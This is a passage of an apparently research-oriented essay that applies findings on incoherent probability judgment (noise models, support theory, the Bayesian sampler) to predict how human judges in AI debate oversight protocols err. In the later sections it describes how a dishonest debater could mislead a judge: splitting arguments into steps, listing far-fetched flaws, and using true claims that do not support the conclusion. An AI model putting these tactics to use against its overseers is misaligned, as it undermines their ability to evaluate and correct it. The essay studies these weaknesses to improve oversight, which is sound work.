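With d at 0.1, a claim at 50% stays there, one at 10% rises to 18%, and one at 100% falls to 90%. Asking more judges doesn't remove this shift. For a claim at 90%, it only brings the average closer to 82%. But researchers who knew d could undo the shift by subtracting d from the average and dividing by 1 − 2d, which turns 82% back into 90%.

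The formula also explains why separate ratings of several possibilities add up to too much. If n mutually exclusive possibilities cover every case, their noise-free ratings add up to 1, and their average ratings add up to

sum = (1 − 2d) + n × d = 1 + (n − 2)d

The probabilities given to two possibilities add up to 100%, as they did when medical students rated survival and death. When d is 0.1, the total is 120% for four possibilities and 160% for eight.

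When the n parts make up a larger event, their total exceeds the rating of that event by (n − 1)d, so the decomposition gap is negative. When Hill's search planners rated five segments of the search area, the gap was −25 points, so d would have to be about 0.06. For the planners who rated five ways out, d would have to be about 0.13.

### A 20-point gap from noise alone

For a checklist, the same noise produces a positive gap. Suppose five independent items each have a noise-free rating of 90%, and d is again 0.1:

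| Rating | Without noise | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | 90% | 82% |
| All five items, by multiplying | 59% | 37% |
| The whole checklist, rated directly | 59% | 57% |

The noise hardly changes the rating of the whole, which was already close to 50%. But it lowers the rating of each part by 8 points, and multiplying those ratings compounds the losses. The gap is +20 points, and the judge's rating of the whole is nearly right while her ratings of the parts are misleading. If she had rated the whole by averaging accurate ratings of the parts, the rating of the whole would be the misleading one.

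An experimenter could detect this gap only if the judge accepted that the items were independent. Otherwise, five separate ratings of 82% are consistent with any probability from 10% to 82% for the whole claim.

For two independent parts, the formula always gives a positive gap of between d² and d(1 − d). If d is 0.1, the gap is 1 to 9 points. The gap is also positive for longer lists. Noise would therefore produce a gap in the direction that experimenters usually find, both for separately rated alternatives and for checklists. The gap's size for five items is an extrapolation, because Costello and Watts's experiments used only pairs of events.

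### Why noise does not fully explain the physicians' forecasts

The physicians' average ratings of four possible outcomes of a heart attack added up to 164%, including 14% for dying in hospital. The model predicts a total of 1 + 2d for four outcomes, so d would have to be 0.32 to produce 164%. But with that much noise, even an impossible outcome would get an average rating of 32%. The 14% rating means d can be at most 0.14, so noise can explain a total of at most 128%.

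This test assumes that the four groups of physicians had the same underlying beliefs, that those beliefs added up to 100%, and that one value of d applied to every question. It also assumes that physicians misread cases equally often in both directions. If they only ever mistook other outcomes for the one in the question, the limit would rise to 142%, which is still too low. Ratings of survival and death could then add up to as much as 114%, but the medical students' ratings added up to 99%.

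The small sample is a bigger weakness. Only about 13 physicians rated each outcome, so the 14% average is imprecise. The confidence interval for the total starts at 134%, which would require a d of only 0.17. The result is good but not conclusive evidence that noise is not the whole explanation.

The experiment on college majors supports the same conclusion. If d is fixed, the total should be the same for every course, but it was higher for courses that fitted all four majors. Noise could explain this only if people misread more cases when the evidence was stronger.

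### Sums in which the noise cancels

Moving every term of the rule for "A or B" to one side gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the model, noise adds d to each of the four ratings and shrinks the rest of each rating by the same proportion. Two of the ratings are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel, and the average should be zero however noisy people are.

Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people how likely various weather conditions were on a random day in Ireland, using 12 pairs such as "cloudy" and "cold". People committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, but the sum, which should be zero, averaged only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Individual values varied widely. In a second experiment, with 66 students, the sum averaged −3.90 points, and another sum that should be zero averaged +3.82. In a later version of the model, such small deviations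 come from extra noise in questions that contain "and" or "or".

The researchers also calculated sums in which one d should be left over, such as

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

This is the decomposition gap with its sign reversed, for a claim such as "cold" split into "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy". Four sums of this kind averaged between 23 and 27 points. Two others averaged 49 and 53 points, about twice as much, which fits the model's prediction that they leave 2d rather than d.

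These results imply that d is about 0.25, which seems too high for slips of memory alone, but Costello and Watts use misreading to represent noise from any source. If d were 0.25, the five-item checklist would have a gap of 38 points, and no event could get an average rating below 25%. However, the physicians gave death in hospital 14%.

Weighted averaging can produce a sum of zero, although Costello and Watts argue that people who used rules of thumb instead of probability theory would have no reason to produce one. Suppose A is at 80% and B at 50%, and people give 80% of the weight to the less likely event when judging "A and B" and to the more likely event when judging "A or B". They rate "A and B" at 56% and "A or B" at 74%. These add up to 130%, the same as A and B separately, so the sum is zero. They would also rate "A and not B" at 56%, so the two parts of A would add up to 112%, which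 is 32 points more than A. The sums therefore show that errors cancel in a regular way, but they don't show that noise causes the errors.

In the second experiment, students with higher estimates of d, the noise in their judgments, also committed more conjunction fallacies. Costello and Watts treat this as evidence against averaging, which they expect to produce fewer fallacies when noise is high. But they calculated d partly from the same conjunction ratings they used to count fallacies, so anyone who overrated conjunctions would tend to have both a high d and many fallacies.

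### Can noise explain the conjunction fallacy?

If A and "A and B" are almost equally likely, random variation will sometimes make the estimate for the conjunction higher. In the basic model, this can happen at most half the time, far less often than in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts think features of the task inflate the Linda figures, and note that more controlled experiments usually find rates of about 50% or lower. *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) challenges their explanation of the fallacy.

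The averages are harder to explain. In the 2021 replication of the Linda problem, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" was about twice that for "bank teller". The basic model cannot give a conjunction a higher average than one of its parts. The later version can, because it adds extra noise to conjunctions, which pulls their average ratings further towards 50%. For example, suppose the noise-free ratings are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". If the noise rate d is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the average ratings are 14% and 22%.

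Averaging someone's answers may not remove the conjunction fallacy. Nilsson and colleagues asked people the same questions twice and found more fallacies in the averages of the two answers than in the individual answers. Costello and Watts produced the same pattern in a simulation, with fallacies in 16% of single answers and 19% of averages. Their explanation is that people round their answers, so they often give a conjunction and its part the same rating, and averaging breaks some of those ties by leaving the conjunction rated higher than its part.

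### A sensible correction for small samples

The pull towards 50% may be useful. Someone who has seen one ball thrown at a coconut, and seen it knock the coconut down, should not conclude that every throw will succeed. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people allow for this. They recall or imagine N cases, find that the event happens in S of them, and give the rating

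(S + β) / (N + 2β)

Here β represents what people expect before they consider any cases. It works like adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. If β is 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1.

On average, this formula gives the same ratings as the noise model with d = β/(N + 2β). If β is 1 and the judge thinks of eight cases, d is 0.1 and the checklist gap is again 20 points. If she thinks of 98 cases, d is 0.01 and the gap falls to about 2 points. In Costello and Watts's basic model, thinking of more cases would make her answers less variable but leave the gap unchanged, because she would still misread the same share of them.

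Zhu and colleagues show that correcting for small samples makes individual ratings more accurate when β roughly fits the situation, although it makes them less consistent with one another. A judge who stopped correcting could therefore have a smaller average gap but less accurate ratings.

The two models also differ on conditional ratings, which the chain rule requires. In the noise model, someone rating "A given B" recalls cases of B and counts how many are also A, and can misread both. In the Bayesian sampler, the rater considers only cases of B and applies the usual correction. If the noise-free rating of each checklist item is 90% given the earlier ones, and d is 0.1, the sampler predicts a rating of 82% for each. It therefore predicts the same 20-point gap even when the items depend on one another.

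To compare the models, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related kinds of weather ("icy" and "frosty", "normal" and "typical"). For each pair, they calculated four sums that should average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted. A second experiment, with 84 students and less closely related events, could not distinguish between the models this way.

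The sampler fitted students' average answers better than the noise model did for 40 of 59 students in the first experiment and 52 of 84 in the second. It fitted the full spread of their answers better only if the students considered few cases. The researchers point out that the noise model would make the same average predictions if it treated conditional ratings the way the sampler does. The results are therefore better evidence about how people handle conditional questions than about whether noise or a correction causes the pull.

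Repeated ratings of the same event offer another way to compare Costello and Watts's basic model with the Bayesian sampler. In the basic model, answers vary equally for every event. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the Bayesian sampler instead predicts the most variation for events rated near 50%. The paper also reports parallels between the ratings of language models and people.

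### The examples that come to mind first

Neither model explains why listing examples changes a single rating. The list doesn't change which cases count, so the same noise or correction should give the same average rating.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman propose in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people think of only some of the possibilities, starting from the examples in the question and tending to move to similar ones. If the question starts with a likely case, people tend to find other likely cases nearby. If it starts with an unlikely one, they may stop before they reach the likely ones. This would explain why mentioning horses lowered ratings of the claim that Sarah hates some types of pets. The researchers both raised and lowered ratings in the same kind of task by changing how typical the examples were.

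One person's train of thought is partly random, but everyone who reads the same question starts with the same examples, so averaging their answers would leave this bias in place. The bias also depends on the wording, unlike a uniform pull towards 50%, so researchers could not remove it with a single value of d.

Ease of recall can also create a shared bias without a list. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "-ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "-ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every one of them also has "n" as its sixth letter.

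### Rating while distracted

If people overrate a possibility because they consider too few alternatives, distraction should make this worse. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, tested this with 167 people. Participants watched what four imaginary customers ordered over 50 days, each from a menu of eight items. They then rated how likely each customer was to order each item while remembering either one letter or eight letters. The ratings for the eight items totaled 262% on average with one letter and 272% with eight.

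In a second experiment, 73 students tapped keys in response to tones as they gave their ratings. For six of the eight items, the ratings added up to 177% when the tones followed a predictable order and 192% when the order was random. The correct total was 88%.

Sprenger and colleagues conclude that distraction limits how many alternatives people can compare at once. People with more working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also had lower totals in the first experiment. But distraction explains only a small part of the excess, since the total was 262% even when people had only one letter to remember.

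The results don't rule out noise or small samples as explanations. For eight items, the noise model predicts a total of 1 + 6d, so a rise in d from 0.27 to 0.29 would produce the change in the first experiment. The Bayesian sampler could also explain the change if distracted people think of fewer cases. Dasgupta and colleagues only partly confirmed their predictions about distraction and time pressure.

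### Recent comparisons

Another group of models uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how answering one question can change how someone thinks about the next. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) compared an early quantum model with the noise model in four experiments and found that the noise model fitted people's answers better. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer version, the Quantum Sequential Sampler, which adds a process that turns beliefs into numerical ratings.

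*Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities* tests this version of the quantum model against the noise model and the Bayesian sampler on the largest set of probability judgments so far. It uses 16 sums of ratings that should each equal 100%. The quantum model came closest to people's answers, while the other two fit even the average answers poorly.

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, also gave more consistent ratings. The quantum model fit this pattern best, though not perfectly. Because consistency varies between people, a value of d estimated from one group of judges may not work for correcting another group's ratings.

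## What do these findings predict about a debate judge?

The psychological findings suggest that a debate judge will overrate long arguments, give too little weight to errors nobody has located, and change her ratings when a debater lists possible errors. These predictions extrapolate from studies in which people rated diseases, bets and court cases, none of which included AI debaters arguing before a judge.

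### From sound steps to possible flaws

Support theory describes events that can happen in any one of several ways, such as a natural death, which could be from heart disease, cancer or another cause. Arguments in debates more often need all of their steps to be right. But the opposite of "all five steps are sound" is "at least one step is flawed", which, like a natural death, can happen in several ways.

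In support theory, the items on the list exclude one another, but two steps of an argument can both be flawed. Sorting the cases by the first flawed step removes this overlap. Suppose a judge gives each of five steps a 90% chance of being sound, assuming all the earlier ones are sound. The chance that step 1 is flawed is 10%, and the chance that step 2 is the first flawed step is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. For the last three steps, the chances are 8.1%, 7.3% and 6.6%. The total is a 41% chance that at least one step is flawed, which leaves a 59% chance that all five are sound.

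If the judge rates the whole argument at 80%, and her ratings of opposite statements add up to 100%, she rates "at least one step is flawed" at 20%. Her decomposition gap is +21 points for the argument and −21 points for the claim that it has a flaw. The positive gaps for checklists and the negative gaps for natural deaths could therefore reflect the same error of giving too little weight to possibilities that a description packs together. But they may have separate causes, since someone who averages the step ratings will overrate the argument without thinking about flaws.

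### Prediction 1: Judges overrate arguments with many steps

These findings predict that a judge will rate an argument higher than her ratings of its steps imply, and that the gap will grow with the number of steps. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attribute this kind of error to anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. For a series of events, the obvious starting number is the probability of a single event. In one experiment on anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

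Suppose a judge starts at 90%, her rating for each of n independent steps, and adjusts only halfway to the correct answer:

gap = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.9^n)

The gap is about 5 points for two steps, 15 for five and 28 for ten. Irvine's mock jurors seem to have adjusted even less, since they rated a case about the same whether it had two elements or four.

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people to estimate the chance that three independent events would all happen. Most participants saw three partly black spinners and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. Others read the three probabilities as numbers. Only 22% of them rated all 12 combinations no higher than the least likely event in each. Even those who broke this rule at most twice gave an average estimate of at least 1% to combinations with a true chance of 0.2%. Fischhoff also cites a 1969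 experiment in which people preferred a gamble that required four events to an equally good gamble on one event. An example would be preferring four events at 80% each to a single event at 41%.

The prediction is wrong if judges who rate each step given the earlier ones show no positive gap, or if the gap is no larger for eight steps than for two. Much longer arguments would be a less useful test because a gap caused by noise alone can shrink as steps are added. For example, if each step had a 90% probability and judges misread one case in ten, the gap would rise from 8 points for two steps to 24 for ten, then fall to 18 for twenty.

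### Prediction 2: Approving each step lets weak arguments through

A judge who accepts every step she considers at least 90% likely will accept all ten steps of an argument if she considers each exactly 90% likely. If those probabilities are right and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 35% chance of being sound. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would need a probability of about 99%. The findings predict that she will not raise her standard for each step as arguments get longer.

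The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out show how little debaters can disagree about the probability of a single claim. One argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. For the smallest claims, the largest disagreement between the debaters was about 100% versus 96%. Even so, if 30 independent claims each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%.

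Jurors can avoid a similar problem in court by rejecting the whole claim, as Schwartz and Sober argue, but a judge can't do this when a debate ends with a ruling on one small step. A capable opponent can reduce the danger by directing the judge to the weakest step, so the prediction matters most for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the mistake. The prediction is wrong if judges hold each step of a longer argument to a higher standard, high enough that the long arguments they accept are sound as often as the short ones.

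### Prediction 3: Judges give too little weight to an error nobody can locate

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If the debater says only that there is an error somewhere, these findings predict that the judge will give this less weight than the possible errors would get combined if the judge rated each one separately. The mechanics who put too few cases under "all other problems" made a similar mistake.

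Two experiments tested "at least one" claims more directly. In another of Bar-Hillel's bets, people chose between one draw with a 50% chance of success and seven draws with a 10% chance each, where a single success was enough to win. Most chose the single draw, although the other bet had a 52% chance of winning. Fischhoff asked people for the chance that at least one of his 12 sets of spinners would come up all black. Every group gave a lower figure than its ratings of the individual sets implied. Tversky and Kahneman expect people to underestimate the risk that a nuclear reactor or a human body will fail in the same way, because each can fail if any one essential part does. A long argument can also fail if any one essential part does.

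But a judge may have a good reason to discount a vague objection. Suppose she thinks there is a 41% chance that an argument contains a flaw, and that the opponent would find 80% of such flaws. If the opponent finds nothing, the probability of a flaw should fall to

(0.41 × 0.2) / (0.41 × 0.2 + 0.59) = 12%

If the opponent would almost never find the flaw, the judge's estimate should hardly change. In obfuscated arguments, the judge can't tell how likely the opponent would be to find it. A debater may know from long experience how easy it is to find errors in a certain kind of argument, but Barnes and Christiano point out that this knowledge is hard to convey in a debate.

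The rules can also put an honest debater at a disadvantage even if the judge makes no mistakes. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater who gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

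Judges would refute the prediction only if the probability they gave to "at least one step is flawed" was as high as the sum of the probabilities they gave to each step being the first flawed one. They would need the same information in both cases, including how hard the flaws are to find.

### Prediction 4: Listing far-fetched flaws can make an argument look stronger

Suppose a debater says that a software change could fail because "a cosmic ray corrupted the test results, someone sabotaged the compiler or something else went wrong". A judge may rate this as less likely than "something went wrong", and so become more confident in the argument that the change is safe.

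The premise is that people think of the listed examples instead of more typical ones, as they seem to have done when Hadjichristidis and colleagues named horses as a type of pet that Sarah might hate. In a later paper on similar and varied examples, Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite experiments that found the same pattern in estimates of spending and how long tasks would take.

The prediction applies only when the judge gives the list a single rating. If she rates each far-fetched flaw separately and someone adds up the ratings, a longer list can only raise the total.

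*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) offers another explanation for why weak points can backfire. A juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence may become less convinced that the defendant is guilty, because she assumes the prosecutor would have used stronger evidence if there were any. A debate judge could reasonably infer that a critic who mentions only cosmic rays and sabotage also has nothing stronger.

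The two explanations differ when the argument's defender supplies the list. The judge then has no reason to think these are the best objections available, so a higher rating for the argument would suggest that the list made her overlook more likely flaws. The prediction is wrong if a single rating of the argument does not rise even though she finds the listed flaws unusual and unlikely.

### Prediction 5: Verdicts between two debaters look consistent

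In a debate where exactly one debater must be right, one group of judges could rate the chance that debater A is right, and another group the chance that debater B is right. The two averages should add up to about 100%, as they did when medical students rated a patient's chances of surviving and dying.

We can infer little from this about whether the judges are consistent in other ways. If a judge gives the five-step argument 80% and its critic 20%, her verdicts total 100%, so an experiment that checked only that total would miss her 21-point gap.

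The premise has exceptions, such as the obscure facts for which Macchi and colleagues found that judged probabilities totaled less than 100%. Judges will know little about the subject of many debates, so their totals could also fall below 100%. Totals that were consistently far above or consistently far below 100% would refute the prediction.

It also doesn't apply if both debaters could be wrong, because there are then three possibilities. The judge may give "neither is right" too little weight because that option packs together every answer that neither debater proposed. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that the judge decides which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true, which leaves her with only two options.

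### Prediction 6: Listing alternative lines of support helps a claim

Some claims are true if any one of their supports holds. For example, "We would catch a fault in this change before it did any harm" is true if the tests, the monitoring system or an engineer would catch the fault in time. A judge is likely to rate this claim as more probable when the debater lists the three safeguards, because *Support Theory* reports that unpacking an event raises its judged probability.

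The increase is a sign of inconsistency only if the judge already knew about all three safeguards. Otherwise she has learned something new and should change her mind. The prediction is wrong if her rating stays the same or falls when the list reminds her of strong safeguards that she had read about but might have overlooked. A list of weak or odd safeguards could lower her rating, for the same reason that listing far-fetched flaws in an argument can make it seem stronger.

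Rating the safeguards separately could inflate the claim's estimated probability much more. The essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about this risk when someone lists many ways for a claim to be true. For example, if ten independent safeguards each have a 2% chance of catching a fault, the chance that at least one catches it is 18%. If the judge gives each one 10%, the combined estimate is 65%.

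### A worked example

The debate below and its numbers are invented. Debater A argues in five steps that a software change is safe. Debater B is sure that one of the steps is wrong but can't say which. The company will release the change only if the judge thinks it is at least 75% likely to be safe. For simplicity, "safe" here means that all five steps are sound.

The judge gives each step a 90% chance of being sound, assuming the earlier ones are. She already knows about every kind of flaw the debaters mention, so their lists give her no new evidence. Her support for "every step is sound" is 8 whatever they list. Her support for "at least one step is flawed" is 2 when they list no flaws, 3 when they list typical ones, and 1 when they list far-fetched ones.

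| How the judge arrives at her rating | At least one flaw | Every step sound | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears only that there is an error somewhere | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| She hears a list of typical flaws | 27% | 73% | No |
| She hears a list of far-fetched flaws | 11% | 89% | Yes |
| She rates each step, and the chain rule combines her ratings | 41% | 59% | No |

Her overall rating of 80% is 21 points higher than the 59% implied by her ratings of the steps, which is consistent with prediction 1. If she instead rules on one step at a time and accepts anything at 90% or above, A wins on all five steps and the company releases the change. This is the error described in prediction 2, because her own ratings of the steps give the change only a 59% chance of being safe.

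The judge gives B's vague objection a 20% chance of being right, although her ratings for the steps imply a 41% chance of a flaw, as in prediction 3. B could block the release by listing ordinary faults, such as a wrong value or a data leak, even though the judge already knew these were possible. But if A first says that only something like sabotage or a cosmic ray could cause a problem, the judge's rating of A's claim rises to 89%, as in prediction 4.

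The example doesn't show which rating is correct. If noise had lowered the judge's rating of each step from an accurate 95%, the correct rating for the whole argument would be 77%. Her overall impression would then be close to correct, and the company would be right to release the change.

### Who chooses the decomposition

A debater who controls how an argument is split can push the verdict in either direction, depending on how the judge's ratings are combined. If she approves steps one at a time, more steps help the defender. An argument she rates at 59% as a single step would fail a 90% standard, but it would pass if split into five steps that she rates at 90% each. If a rule multiplies her ratings, more steps tend to help the critic. If she never rates a step above 99%, an argument with 100 steps would score at most 37%, even if every step were certain.

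The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the second problem the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination and put Trump's chance of winning it at 2%, which is about what six stages at 50% each would give. Trump won the nomination. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk summarises the worry that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

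The incentives are reversed for a claim that needs only one of its parts to be true. Splitting it into more parts helps the claim if a rule combines the judge's ratings of the parts, but hurts it if the judge must find at least one part convincing on its own.

When the judge gives only an overall rating, how the doubt is spread across the steps may also matter. Fischhoff split the same overall probability among three spinners in different ways. For example, a 12.5% chance could come from three spinners at 50%, or from spinners at 25%, 59% and 84%. People who mostly obeyed the rule about the least likely event rated the even splits about twice as likely as the most uneven ones. Similarly, a debater might hide a weak step by spreading its doubt over several stronger-looking ones. But the effect almost disappeared when people read the probabilities as numbers, so asking the judge to write down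 a number for each step might prevent it.

The order of the steps could matter too. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 when the sequence started with 8 and 512 when it started with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. A judge who forms her impression from the first few steps might likewise overrate an argument that puts its strongest steps first.

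The rules that Barnes and Christiano describe let both debaters propose which dispute to pursue, or give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. The critic therefore has some control over which part of the argument the judge examines, but the defender still decides how to divide it.

### Does hearing both sides cancel the effects?

Support theory suggests that debate might cancel the unpacking effect, because each debater's list would offset the other's. If A's list raises the support for the argument from 8 to 12 and B's list raises the support for a flaw from 2 to 3, the judged probability of a flaw stays at 20%.

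Redelmeier and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors compare possibilities at the same level of detail instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against a vague alternative, and say that spelling out the alternatives may reduce overconfidence. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to spell out the alternatives for the judge. When A names far-fetched flaws, B can also respond by naming likelier ones, or point out that five steps at 90% each leave a 59% chance that all five are right.

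But the effects of two lists cancel only if they raise the support for both sides in the same proportion. Even then the original error would remain, because the 20% given to the flaw in this example was already too low. An honest debater who can't locate a mistake may also have nothing specific to list, while her opponent can describe every step of a false argument in detail.

Explaining the error may not be enough either, since only a minority of people found the correct argument about Linda more convincing. The lawyers studied by Fox and Birke showed that familiarity with opposing arguments does not always prevent such errors, although they were forecasting trials rather than listening to two opponents argue about the same steps.

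Hearing a second side could even make matters worse. Psychologists have found that a weak case for one side often makes people more confident in the other, especially if the other side has already made a strong case. If an honest debater replies to a detailed false argument with only "there is an error somewhere", she might leave the judge more convinced by that argument than if she had said nothing. The effects are more likely to cancel when both debaters can name specific and plausible points, which obfuscated arguments prevent.

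## What have experiments with debate and step-by-step judging shown so far?

A 2020 experiment came closer than any other human experiment to measuring a decomposition gap, but its judges rated whole claims and their parts on different evidence. Later debate studies have mainly recorded verdicts on whole claims. The most direct measurements come from language models answering questions outside debates, and their gaps vary in size and direction.

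### Rating claims about film reviews one step at a time

Researchers at the organisation Ought tested factored evaluation in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). In factored evaluation, different judges each rate one step of an argument without seeing the rest, and a rule combines their ratings.

For each argument, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims and short quotes from the review, even if the claim was false. A second expert picked quotes to undermine each step.

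Some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotes for and against it. In the longest version, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotes. Some judges of this version rated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes, and others rated how likely the main claim was, assuming all its subclaims were true. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting the main claim only if every step got a high enough rating.

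At least four people rated each step, so Ought also had to choose which of their ratings to use (the median, for example, or one near the bottom) and how high it had to be. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 ratings:

| What the judges saw | Ratings | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 826 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotes | 344 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
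| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 1,552 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The accuracy figures in the first two rows include two extra claims.)

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The researchers chose the settings for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With three other settings, the version with subclaims scored 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67. Adding subclaims to the quotes changed the verdict on only a few claims, and Ought does not conclude that it helped.

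For arguments with subclaims, the best setting rejected a step if roughly its lowest rating was 23% or less. An average argument collected about 32 ratings across its steps, so one very sceptical judge could get it rejected. This worked fairly well because extremely low ratings were more common in arguments for false claims. When Ought used each step's 25th-percentile rating, nine arguments for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim.

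Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Most steps had an average rating above 50%, even when the claim they supported was false, so a rule accepting every step above that threshold would have accepted many bad arguments.

### Why false claims passed

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more moderate rule, which let nine false claims pass. In eight of these cases, judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. Eight of the nine arguments also had steps that were too complicated.

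One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes from Ebert's review called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but the second expert could reply only with short quotes, and no short quote was enough to show it.

Another argument concerned a film banned in China. Its subclaims established that the reviewer had discussed the film's political message and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The main claim was that he was glad the *political message* was spreading, but he was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that the subclaims failed to support the main claim, and no quote from the review could be used to show this. In OpenAI's experiments, dishonest debaters had similarly misled judges with true claims that did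 not support their conclusion.

### Why Ought's ratings do not give a decomposition gap

The judges who saw only the claim had no evidence about the film, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. The other two groups saw different amounts of text, so a difference between their ratings of a claim and the verdict on its parts could come from the evidence rather than from inconsistency.

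The ratings of the steps also don't determine a single probability for the main claim. Suppose judges rate four independent subclaims at 80% each, and give the main claim 80% if all four are true. The probability that all five claims are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. But the main claim could still be true if a subclaim is false, and Ought never asked how likely that was, so any rating of the main claim from 33% to 92% would be consistent with these answers.

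The weakest-link rule skips this calculation. If the standard for each step is 75%, the rule accepts the argument whether the right figure for the whole argument is 33% or 92%. Approving each step can therefore let weak arguments through, as Prediction 2 describes. However, this problem comes from Ought's rule and does not show that Ought's judges would have overrated the whole argument.

### The judges in OpenAI's debates

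Barnes and Christiano also had trouble with judges in their debates about physics. They first recruited people through an online service, but many judgments were poor, apparently in part because of inattention or bad reasoning. They then added a short test, which people passed only if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The wrong answer showed that the debate problems would still be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano don't say how many people failed. The judges who passed were probably more careful than the typical person, so these debates may understate the errors that unscreened judges would make.

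When debaters disagree by as little as about 100% against 96%, as in the physics arguments the researchers mapped out, the judge may need to be 99% confident for the honest debater to score higher. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9%, the dishonest one gives it 96%, and each scores the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer. The honest debater scores 0.04 more than her opponent if the judge finds the claim true, but 3.69 less if the judge finds it false. On average, she comes out ahead only if the judge is at least 98.9% likely to find it true.

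In Costello and Watts's noise model, a person's ratings of a claim that is certainly true average at least 99% only if she misreads no more than one case in a hundred. Few people may be that reliable. An honest debater could therefore lose because of ordinary noise in the rating of one small claim, even before that rating is combined with others.

### What later studies asked human judges

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Judges answered questions about a passage they could not read, and they did better with debate. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that a judge who simply trusts such a consultant will do badly. It is therefore easier for debate to outperform this consultant than an adviser who is usually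 right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates between two copies of GPT-4o about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges called each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after three rounds in which they could question the debaters. Judges were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with a consultant, who again argued for an assigned side. Judges saw new evidence before giving the second rating, so a change between the two ratings does not show that they were inconsistent.

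Recchia and colleagues tested simpler forms of help. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with an AI model. People who also read an AI-written argument for each answer, a kind of one-turn debate, got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who only chatted and 75% for the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They rated the probability of each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them received research questions from GPT-4 that could help them check its answer. These questions split the task into smaller ones, somewhat as a debater would, but participants didn't have to rate the answers to them. The research questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without.

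The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as she learned more. Participants often said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. If its answer is 75% likely to be right and the research would expose 40% of errors, finding no error should raise the probability only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%.

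This fits Prediction 3, that judges give too little weight to an error nobody can locate. But the participants were not judging a debate, and GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, all of which may have been unusually hard to check. Neither *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* nor Recchia and colleagues had people rate both a claim and its parts.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

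Many recent debate experiments use a language model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the answer. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this setup with a consultant that defends an answer it chooses.

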